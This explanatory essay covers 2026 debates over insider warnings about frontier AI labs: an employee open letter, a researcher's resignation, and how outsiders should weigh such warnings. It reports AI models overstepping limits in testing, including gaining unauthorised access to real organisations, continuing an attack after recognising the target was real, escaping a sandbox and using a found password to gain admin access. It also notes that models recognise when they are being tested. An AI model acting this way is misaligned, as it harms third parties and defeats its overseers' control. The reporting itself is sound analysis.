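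The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by then, and neither had noticed. The Associated Press reported this as hacking in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). Anthropic thought it was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because a setup error had given the models internet access and the testers had told them they had none.

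That defence is reasonable for much of what happened, but not all of it. According to Anthropic, one model worked out that its target was real and continued the attack anyway, while the newest of the three models stopped. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given that model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

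### "Pacing the Frontier"

Lab employees published their open letter on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure and two days before Anthropic's. The Hugging Face breach probably helped the letter gather signatures more than it shaped the request. Some signers mentioned recent events, but the letter does not refer to any incident, and Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development.

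thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text of the short letter. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They said this could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, so society might need the option to buy time. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that there is no way yet to slow everyone together. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

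The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not say what the tools were. Brundage's 2024 essay gives an idea of the technical problem. A company or country has to prove that it is keeping to an agreement without revealing its secrets, a difficulty that has also held back arms control. Computing hardware may help, because inspectors can detect and count it, and few firms make the most advanced chips. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, pointed out that competitors who agree to slow down together may also face legal obstacles under antitrust law.

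Press reports gave between 1,100 and 1,300 signatures because the list kept growing. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 1,293 by the morning of 30 July, according to Notebookcheck, and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. In akrolsmir's copy of the list from the first day, 533 of the signers worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

Later that evening, Andrew Trask compared the totals with staff numbers on LinkedIn and estimated that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough because LinkedIn's staff counts are inexact and some of the Google signers may work outside DeepMind. Most employees had not signed the letter within a day, but they did not necessarily disagree with it. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than other employees.

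The signers all wanted the option of a slowdown or pause, but they disagreed about whether to use it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. A third OpenAI employee, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause.

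Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the signers had conceded too much to get this breadth. He wrote that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would not open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures to a reader and the end of humanity to a signer. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many senior people to sign. The public would have learned more from a blunter letter about what some signers feared, but probably far fewer people would have signed it. Jacob Coxon, who signed, was much blunter when he resigned in September.

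### When the boss signs too

Several people who had protested earlier now signed a letter that their employers supported. Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler had signed the Right to Warn letter, and Jan Leike had publicly rebuked OpenAI when he left. All three signed the new letter alongside Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

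Employees who protest against their leaders reveal a disagreement inside the company, and they usually ask for something the leaders could grant. In 2024, lab employees supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that OpenAI's management opposed. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter calling for limits on military AI, while their employers were reportedly negotiating an arrangement with the US military that Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the signatories accused officials of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". Executives at either company could have met much of the letter's demand by refusing the contract.

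"Pacing the Frontier" required nothing of its signers' own companies, so it reveals less about conflict inside the labs. But executives see more of a company's plans than most researchers do, and they usually have commercial reasons to reassure the public. Their warnings that AI could outrun human control are therefore harder to dismiss as the view of a disaffected minority.

Sceptics suspected the companies of advertising their products' power, or of seeking rules that would hold back smaller competitors. Google engineer Robert O'Callahan (2026) replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew among the signers was sincere. His account is good evidence about the signers he knew, but weaker evidence about the more than a thousand he didn't. People can also be sincere and still have something to gain. The US government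 had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay another, with few published rules, as Nolan noted. Both companies had reason to want a more predictable system, whatever they believed about the danger.

The executives' signatures also raise the question of what they could do without the government. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI restricted access to the unreleased model and tightened its internal controls, accepting that this would slow its research, so a company can evidently slow some of its work alone, at least for a while. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident may have met the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. When the letter appeared, OpenAI had not said whether it agreed with the experts.

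## Why did a resignation in September 2026 reach so many people?

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He was 27, British and little known outside his field. By the next day his first post had more than 100 million views, far more than Jan Leike's farewell to OpenAI or Mrinank Sharma's to Anthropic ever received.

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and not on safety. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on projects including GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, he told The Wall Street Journal in an interview that the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted. In his thread he said only that he had spent three years at the two companies, but he told Mills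 that four months of that were at Anthropic. Some critics gave a shorter time, including the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who wrote in a reply that he was surprised Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Osterhout (2026) reproduced the reply in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*. By any of these figures, Coxon had spent far longer at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

### What Coxon claimed

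In seven posts, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes, he wrote, but wanted to reach superintelligence first because they did not trust anyone else to act responsibly.

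His most quoted claim was that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press but express their fear in private. He suggested a slowdown, which might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also urged other researchers to reconsider the terms on which they worked.

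He was more measured about Anthropic in interviews. He found its safety work earnest and had not seen the company compromise safety, but he expected that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race eventually cuts corners or skips steps in its oversight. He told Mills that rivalry also distorted people's judgement, and that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pressing on. He told the Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He thought no company could develop such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested.

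Coxon disclosed almost nothing new and acknowledged that he was not revealing any secrets. He mentioned that models now recognise when someone is testing them, but the labs had already published similar findings. His central claim was about what his colleagues believed, which they could confirm or deny in a sentence but outsiders could not check.

### The colleagues who replied

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied about 80 minutes after Coxon's first post. (This timing is calculated from the links that Nolan gives, because X's post ID numbers encode the time of each post.) Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and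 was "not clearly on track" to get one.

Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, a little over four years away, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten years. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, as Stanciuc stressed, and many serious researchers would put it far lower. But it was not unusual for the field. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. In CNN's *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman got Hubinger's number backwards, reporting that he put the chance "under 10%".

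Hubinger soon added that he considered the danger from current models low. That follow-up got much less attention, although *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), on broadcaster Megyn Kelly's website, reported it.

Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, posted about six hours after Coxon, saying first that he was writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something comparably bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think their rivals would be less careful. He added that researchers had ways to "nudge" models towards better behaviour but no reliable way to align them. Joe Benton, also a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly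 accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

None of the three resigned, and Hubinger did not endorse everything in the thread. He confirmed that Anthropic's staff hold the belief Coxon described, but his remark that the company was trying its best is hard to reconcile with the charge that it was acting irresponsibly. A reader who saw only "Jacob is correct here" could easily have missed that his endorsement was partial.

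Anthropic was slower to respond. It had no immediate comment for the Journal, and it referred CNN to Hubinger's follow-up, according to the first version of the story by Gold and colleagues. On Wednesday it said in a statement that it had "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and risks and built its models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. It also supported a lawful and verifiable way for companies to pace the release of powerful models together. On 13 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) pointed out that they agreed on the danger but not the remedy. In an essay published the day before, Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting model training.

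### What 169 million views measure

Coxon's first post had over 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026), and 169 million by the 13th. That was about 28 times the 6.1 million views of Leike's May 2024 post and about 169 times the roughly 1 million views of Sharma's February 2026 post.

X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can add several views. Someone who scrolls past counts the same as someone who reads all seven posts and changes her mind. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press report, treated views as people, writing that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight". The number of people who saw them on X was certainly lower, perhaps much lower, but the count also leaves out everyone who heard about Coxon from television,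 newspapers or friends.

The 169 million figure also covers only the first post, in which Coxon announced his resignation and made the accusation about gambling with lives. The claim that AI could kill everyone came in his third post, which has a separate view count that the press did not report. The 169 million figure therefore doesn't measure how many times people saw the extinction claim, although many who saw the first post will have seen that claim in a news story or in Hubinger's reply.

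Reposts are a somewhat better measure than views because they take a deliberate act. Coxon's post had 164,000 reposts by mid-September and Sharma's had about 5,000 after two days, a ratio of 33 to 1, which is much smaller than the gap in views. Sharma's post got about one repost for every 200 views, and Coxon's about one for every 1,000. This would be expected if X showed Coxon's post to a great many people with no particular interest in AI. Neither views nor reposts measure how many people agreed. Some people who reposted Coxon's post were hostile to it, and critics added to its views whenever they opened it to write a reply.

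Even with all these deductions, something unusual happened. Coxon had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday and was giving long interviews by Thursday.

### Why this post?

paddo attributes the reach to the replies. Safety researchers had been resigning with the same message for two years, the argument runs, and their former colleagues had mostly stayed silent. This time people with senior jobs confirmed the warning in public, which turned one man's claim into something closer to a disclosure. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, is useful evidence for this because Cal Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that systems of this kind can become superintelligent at all. He had heard such things from departing employees before, but found Hubinger's and Marks's responses "more shocking". Gold and colleagues also wrote that Coxon's post gained attention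 after Hubinger commented on it.

The timing is compatible with this, since Hubinger replied early enough to have influenced most of the views. But paddo overstates the case by listing Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among those who turned the resignation into a disclosure. Pachocki's call for "extreme caution" appeared on Sunday 6 September, two days before Coxon posted, so it was not a reply to him. This is a problem for the theory, because if a senior insider's word were enough, Pachocki's essay should have caused a sensation by itself, and the press reported none. Anthropic had also warned in June that people might lose control of self-improving AI, in a post that 6abc's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* covered. Perhaps people responded to the combination of a man who quit over the danger and a former colleague who agreed with him and stayed.

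The message may have mattered more than paddo allows, because it differed somewhat from earlier ones. In his most widely quoted line, Leike complained about his employer's priorities. Sharma wrote of interconnected crises and, as Gizmodo noted, referred readers in a footnote to a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism". Coxon named two companies and told readers plainly that they might die. Plain wording alone was not enough, though, since Steven Adler had called the race a "very risky gamble" in January 2025 without any comparable reaction.

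Coxon told Wired that it was "basically a question of timing", and pointed to the test models that had recently escaped their sandboxes. A reader in 2024 had to imagine an AI system acting against its makers' wishes. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that models in testing had broken into other organisations' systems, and a Meta model had also escaped its test environment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Coxon could cite these incidents in his warning, while Sharma, in February, could not. The incidents explain less well why Coxon's post did so much better than other warnings that summer, which could have cited them too.

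Lichtenberg gives more weight to hostility to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Many Americans had come to associate AI with higher electricity bills and unwelcome construction, and people who already resent an industry have a reason to share an attack on it. Opposition became a majority view in February and March 2026, according to several trackers he cites. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed data centres, moved to pause or restrict them.

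This explanation fits the order of events well. Hinton spoke in 2023, when data centres were not yet a political issue, and Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning. But it is a correlation across a handful of resignations, and AI's capabilities, the number of its users and the record of incidents all grew over the same years. The grievances also differ. People can worry about their electricity bills without believing in superintelligence, and Coxon did not mention electricity in the claims that made him famous. British politicians took up his warning within about two days, which American disputes over land and electricity cannot easily explain.

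The midterm elections gave candidates a motive to spread the story. Abdul El-Sayed, a US Senate candidate in Michigan, told voters that most "tech geeks" do not resign because their technology could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. Investors also had a reason to pay attention. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. It had used its reputation for safety to attract investors, so an insider's accusation of recklessness was financial news as well as technology news. Both motives probably prolonged the story, but they are less likely to have started it, because most candidates and financial reporters react to news that is already spreading.

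Coxon also had help publicising his resignation. He gave the Journal an exclusive interview, which it published 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Sceptics treated these facts, which paddo reports, as signs of an orchestrated campaign. paddo answers that this was an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper agrees to hold a story until a set time. That seems right, and it does not make the warning less sincere. But Coxon's post had national newspaper coverage from the start, whereas Leike and Sharma had simply posted on X. That may account for a fair part of the difference in reach.

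### How a cascade works

Small advantages at the start can grow enormously. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one way in which this happens to beliefs about risk, which they called an availability cascade. The name comes from a habit of mind: people judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Applied to a warning about AI, the process goes roughly like this:

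1. Someone describes a danger in a form that is easy to picture, such as a researcher quitting because his employer's product might kill everyone.
2. People who hear it find the danger easier to imagine, so it seems more likely to them than it did the day before.
3. Some of them repeat it. They may take other people's alarm as a sign that there is something to be alarmed about, or they may not want to look complacent in front of their friends.
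4. Journalists and politicians notice the interest and respond, which produces more mentions.
5. Newcomers now meet the claim everywhere and treat its frequency as evidence, although most of the people repeating it know nothing that the newcomers don't.

The fact that many people shared a warning can be weak evidence that it is true. Suppose a warning is as likely to be true as false, and each reader has a private hunch about it that is right 60% of the time. Readers decide one after another whether to share it, and each can see what the others did. The first two share it because their hunches are that it is true. The third reader's hunch is that it is false, but he can see that two people thought otherwise, and two hunches outweigh one, so he shares it too. Everyone after him is in the same position, so from the third reader on, nobody's choice reveals what that person privately thought.

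The first two readers' hunches raise the odds that the warning is true from even to 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%, and the odds stay there even after a million people have shared it. If those two readers were wrong, the false warning spreads exactly as a true one would have. True warnings are somewhat more likely to start spreading, since hunches are right more often than not, but after that their truth doesn't affect the spread. Lichtenberg, who applies the theory to Coxon, therefore concludes that the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Hinton or Sharma.

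Parts of the Coxon story look very much like this. The view count itself became news, and readers who learned that 100 million people had supposedly seen a post had a new reason to think it was important. Hubinger and Marks fit the pattern poorly. They knew what their colleagues believed and how far the alignment research had got, so they did not have to infer anything from the crowd.

The blogger thezvi preferred another term, according to paddo: "preference cascade", in which people hide an opinion until others reveal theirs, and then speak up in quick succession. This term describes the Anthropic replies better, but not perfectly, because the fear was hardly secret. More than a thousand lab employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier, and Coxon told Time that anyone could find the same fears in the chief executives' public statements.

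### What could settle it

The incidents and the hostility to AI companies probably made the American public more willing to listen in September than in February. The Journal's story and the Anthropic replies then likely helped this post get more attention than other warnings that week. Luck may have mattered as much as the public mood or the publicity, and their effects can't be separated from a single case.

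X probably has the most useful evidence. An hourly record of views would show whether the post was already spreading fast in the 80 minutes before Hubinger replied. If it was, the newspaper story and the first accounts to share the post deserve more of the credit. If views rose sharply after his reply, he deserves more. X could also determine how many views came through his reply, through links from the press and from its own software recommending the post to strangers. A breakdown by place would test the data-centre explanation, which predicts more sharing in districts with a local dispute than in similar districts without one.

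Researchers outside the company could show the thread to randomly chosen groups and ask people whether they would share it. Some groups would see Hubinger's reply and others would not. Some would first see a reminder of the Hugging Face breach, and others an article about electricity prices. To measure the role of luck, the researchers could start the same post in many separate networks, where members see only what others in their own network have shared. If the post spread widely in only a few networks, chance would explain much of Coxon's audience.

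## How much can an outsider infer from a resignation or a letter?

An outsider who hears an insider's warning has to judge separately whether the speaker believes it and whether it is true. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thought Coxon was acting in good faith and that a substantial group of lab employees shared his views. But he also thought complete human extinction was so unlikely that it wasn't worth discussing.

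### What giving up money shows

A costly signal is an act that makes a stated belief more credible because someone faking the belief would lose more by the act than someone who holds it. For example, giving up shares that pay out in 2031 is a small loss to someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2030, but a large one to someone who is only pretending to expect this.

By this test, Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon were probably sincere. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth, and Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. Mills noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and had presumably kept their stock. Their departures are weaker evidence of sincerity, but they may have been just as sincere. A resignation can also bring rewards, such as fame or a job with a campaign group. Fame is unlikely to have motivated Coxon,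 because according to Lambert, nobody, including Coxon, knew his post would spread so far. People who signed "Pacing the Frontier" alongside the chief executive risked much less, so their signatures are weaker evidence of sincerity.

Giving up money is much weaker evidence that a warning is true than that the person giving it is sincere. People who are about to lose a great deal have a reason to check their thinking, so their warnings are probably a little more reliable than those of people who give up little. But people also make sacrifices for sincere beliefs that turn out to be false. In 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return that autumn.

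### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much a resignation should change an outsider's belief that a lab is reckless, meaning that it regularly releases models before finishing the safety tests it promised. Suppose the outsider initially thinks this is 30% likely. She expects two employees a year to resign publicly over safety if the lab is reckless, and 0.6 a year if it is careful, since even a careful lab will have a few unhappy people.

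If people resign independently of one another at a steady average rate, the number of resignations in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is e^−λ, where λ is the yearly average. The chance of at least one is therefore 1 − e^−2, or 86%, at a reckless lab and 1 − e^−0.6, or 45%, at a careful one. The first figure is about 1.9 times the second. By Bayes' rule, the outsider multiplies her starting odds that the lab is reckless by that ratio, which raises them from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 0.82, a probability of about 45%.

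| Public resignations in a year | Chance if the lab is reckless | Chance if it is careful | Probability of recklessness, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 55% | 10% |
| At least one | 86% | 45% | 45% |
| At least three | 32% | 2.3% | 86% |

A single resignation is weak evidence that a lab is reckless, because careful labs have them too, and it can even be mildly reassuring. If the outsider checks the whole year and finds exactly one, her estimate that the lab is reckless falls to 26%, because a reckless lab would probably have had more. Someone who has seen a resignation in the news and hasn't counted the others knows only that there was at least one.

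Three or more resignations would be strong evidence, because a careful lab would rarely have that many by chance. But the 86% figure holds only if the three people decided independently.

### When three resignations are not three pieces of evidence

Suppose instead that half of the people who decide to quit bring two friends with them, at either kind of lab, and that the averages of 2 and 0.6 don't count those friends. A careful lab then has three or more resignations in about one year in four, and seeing that many raises the outsider's estimate from 30% to only 52%. If everyone who decided to quit brought two friends, three resignations would be exactly as strong evidence as one, and her estimate would be 45% again. The same arithmetic applies to imitation, when people resign because a stranger's resignation made it seem normal or admirable.

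Shared beliefs weaken the evidence in a similar way, even among people who have never met. Suppose alarm about AI spreads through the whole industry in one year out of four, and careful labs also average two public resignations in those years. Three or more resignations would then raise the 30% to 59%.

The insiders who issued warnings share friends and beliefs. Coxon, Mrinank Sharma, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks all worked at Anthropic, and several signers of the 2024 letter signed again in 2026. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he and his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly agree that people at the labs "operate with a religious energy", and that working there distorts anyone's view of technical progress. He also suspected, without proof, that Coxon had told advocacy groups of his plan in advance and asked them to spread the word. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast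 the same day. None of this is dishonest, but an outsider who heard from both men that day should not treat their warnings as independent evidence.

Warnings from people who disagree about most other things would be stronger evidence. A product manager with no ties to the AI safety movement who resigned over a skipped test would add much more to what Coxon said than another alignment researcher who resigned over superintelligence.

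Coxon's resignation is very weak evidence of recklessness as the example defines it, because he was warning about where the race would lead, not about anything he had seen Anthropic do.

### What a count of resignations leaves out

Most people who leave a company do so for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer or a sick parent. Nolan reported that public resignations are not uncommon in AI. Andrew Trask's estimate that 533 signers were 9.8% of Anthropic's staff implies that the company had about 5,400 employees in July 2026. If we assume that a tenth of them left each year, which would be an ordinary rate, then 540 people would leave, and three public warnings would come from fewer than one in 150 of them. A lab that grows fivefold should also have about five times as many resignations and public critics, even if it becomes no more reckless. Staff growth therefore probably explains part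 of the increase in warnings since 2023.

Contented employees rarely say so publicly, so outsiders hear disproportionately from unhappy ones. But outsiders can't safely assume that silent employees are contented. In the example, a year without resignations lowers the estimate from 30% to 10%. If secrecy agreements and the threat of lost equity silence three out of four would-be critics at both kinds of lab, such a year lowers it only to 23%. A public resignation is stronger evidence under those conditions, and at least one in the year raises the estimate to 55%. Jan Leike criticized OpenAI publicly despite the threat of losing equity, so his criticism deserves extra weight. Gagging employees is also evidence against a lab if reckless labs are more likely to do it.

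When confidentiality makes a warning vague, an outsider can't tell whether the writer knows a grave secret or nothing new. Sharma's letter has this problem, while Zoë Hitzig gave readers promises they could check. Axios' editors called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. They still thought ignoring the warnings would be reckless, because dozens of people inside the companies had sounded more worried in conversations over the previous months and had seen models the public had not. That is reasonable, though readers can't examine those conversations either.

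Letters such as "Pacing the Frontier" are vague for a different reason. They are worded to attract signers who disagree with each other. An outsider therefore learns less from each signature, and can infer from the total only how many employees accepted the least alarming reading of the text.

### Hidden facts and opinions about public ones

A warning is most useful to outsiders when it reveals a fact that someone can confirm. Once Microsoft had confirmed Kokotajlo's account of its GPT-4 test in India, outsiders could believe it without judging his motives or waiting for more people to resign.

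If an insider only gives an opinion about public facts, outsiders have to rely on their judgement. A lab researcher is an expert, but so are many people who have not resigned. A survey of the field is often a better guide to what experts think, because the people who answer it have not come forward out of alarm. Hubinger and Marks confirmed Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe, but those colleagues could all be mistaken.

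Many lab researchers bet on rapid AI progress before almost anyone else and were right repeatedly, but Lambert argues that this doesn't make them right about what comes next. They expect self-improving AI to accelerate beyond human control, while he expects a "lossy" version, in which models become superhuman at mathematics and programming but remain weak at other kinds of reasoning, and people still hold up much of the work. A reader replied that the Hugging Face breach had already shown a serious loss of control without any self-improvement. An outsider can weigh both arguments without knowing who has resigned.

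Outsiders can also consult Anthropic's prospectus, public since October 2026, which is a better source on the company than any resignation so far. US law requires this document before a first public sale of shares, and investors can sue over false statements in it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Anthropic disclosed four models that had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic also wrote that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. This comes close to what Coxon feared, although prospectuses list many risks that may never materialise.

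### Is the warning an advertisement?

The most common objection to insider warnings is that they advertise the product, since a machine that could end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the companies' alarms part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts from the environmental damage and labour exploitation the companies cause now. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI published a frightening anecdote about GPT-4 but left out the human prompts and interventions behind it. Writers such as Yuval Noah Harari then repeated the story, which Quanta called the best advertising "money can't buy". Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, called this style of publicity "doom trolling" and morally indefensible.

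Some financial analysts agree that fear can be good for business. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that this kind of attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". If AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments have to buy more of it to defend themselves. But Paul Kedrosky told Axios that some investors feared the talk could backfire by prompting the White House to take a share of the company.

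The objection is strongest against the companies themselves and people who still own shares in them. Hubinger posted weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw the post as either a public relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". The objection applies less well to Coxon, because he had no Anthropic shares to promote and asked for a halt to the work that makes the company's products valuable. He still held OpenAI shares, but he had criticised OpenAI too.

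The theory that the companies invented the danger to sell their products also conflicts with the history of the idea. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the theory was "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades, to before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. But if warning of danger reliably helped sell AI, every company selling it should have done so, and in 2023 and 2024 the heads of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, who had as much to gain, mostly played the danger down.

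The day after Coxon resigned, the investor Azeem Azhar proposed a test of whether Anthropic really believed in the danger. If it did, he wrote, it would have to disclose the danger in its prospectus, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Anthropic did disclose it, warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledging that people inside the organisation shared the concern, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The risk factors filled about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages.

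Under Azhar's test, omitting the risk would have been strong evidence of a bluff, but including it is weaker evidence of sincerity, because a company that has warned its investors about a risk is harder to sue when the risk comes true. The filing's tone is more informative. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down quite a lot. If the company thought talk of extinction would excite investors, it would presumably have emphasized the risk.

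A warning can be good publicity and still be true. A possible marketing motive gives outsiders a reason to discount what a company says about its own products, but it isn't evidence that those products are safe.

### Grudges, rivals and professional worriers

Critics also point out that people who leave often have a grievance or a new employer. Leike had both, so an outsider should discount what he said about OpenAI's priorities, but not dismiss it. A truthful critic of an unsafe lab would also have a grievance over safety, so the grievance by itself doesn't count against the warning. It helps to check whether the critic spares the new employer. Leike later signed "Pacing the Frontier", which described a danger from all the leading labs, including his own.

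A subtler objection is that labs hire people for safety work because those people already worry about AI, so their worry is weak evidence of what they found on the job. This is largely right about how worried they are, but less convincing about changes in their worry, because their original temperament doesn't explain why the same kind of people would become more frightened over time. The objection also doesn't apply to Coxon, who worked on building models. Marks wrote that the most senior employees are the most concerned. That might be because they know the most, but it might equally be because the earliest believers in very powerful AI now hold the senior jobs, as Lambert's argument would suggest.

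Selection works in the other direction too. Some of the people most afraid of AI refuse to join a lab, and those who stay have money and friendships that depend on the lab's success. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Warnings without a remedy

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon offered the public no proof and nothing to do. Coxon named no project to shut down and no leader who should resign, and he released no emails. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and predicted that the resulting fear would lead to "terrible policy". Forlini exaggerates slightly, since Coxon did suggest a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but Coxon did not say who would enforce it or how.

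This is a fair criticism of the warning's usefulness, but it has no bearing on whether the warning was true. A geologist who says that a hillside is about to slide may have no idea how to stop it, and the people below still need to know. Forlini herself saw some value in the lack of detail, because it may encourage other researchers to speak without feeling that they must first prove a case. The drawback is that outsiders would then hear more warnings they can't check.

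### Do safety staff reassure outsiders?

When a safety researcher leaves, outsiders may react more to losing someone they relied on than to the warning. Anthropic encourages this reliance. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company pointed to its safeguards and safety work after Coxon's post. Axios compared Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

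The existence of a safety team should not reassure outsiders much. A careful lab will hire safety staff because it needs them, but a reckless one may hire them to look good. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of careful labs and 80% of reckless ones have a safety team. Learning that a lab has one lowers an outsider's estimate of the chance that it is reckless only from 30% to 27%, while learning that it has none raises the estimate to 63%. The absence of a team is therefore much stronger evidence than its presence. Although other OpenAI staff still worked on safety, the company's decision to dissolve its Superalignment team was for this reason worse news than the departure of any one member, whom it could have replaced.

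What safety staff say while employed can matter more than whether they stay. Hubinger kept his job and told the public that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which probably gave outsiders more reason to worry than a silent resignation would have. The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board and safety committee. He wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it before alignment methods improve. Outsiders could take some comfort that OpenAI had given a formal role to someone who said this openly, but hardly any from the opinion itself.

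Outside allies can provide the same kind of reassurance. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by late November Anthropic, by then a public company worth $1 trillion, was losing supporters in the safety movement that had helped create it. People who had trusted the company because of the movement's support now have less reason to, even if they never read a resignation letter.

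## Did the warnings alarm the public, and for how long?

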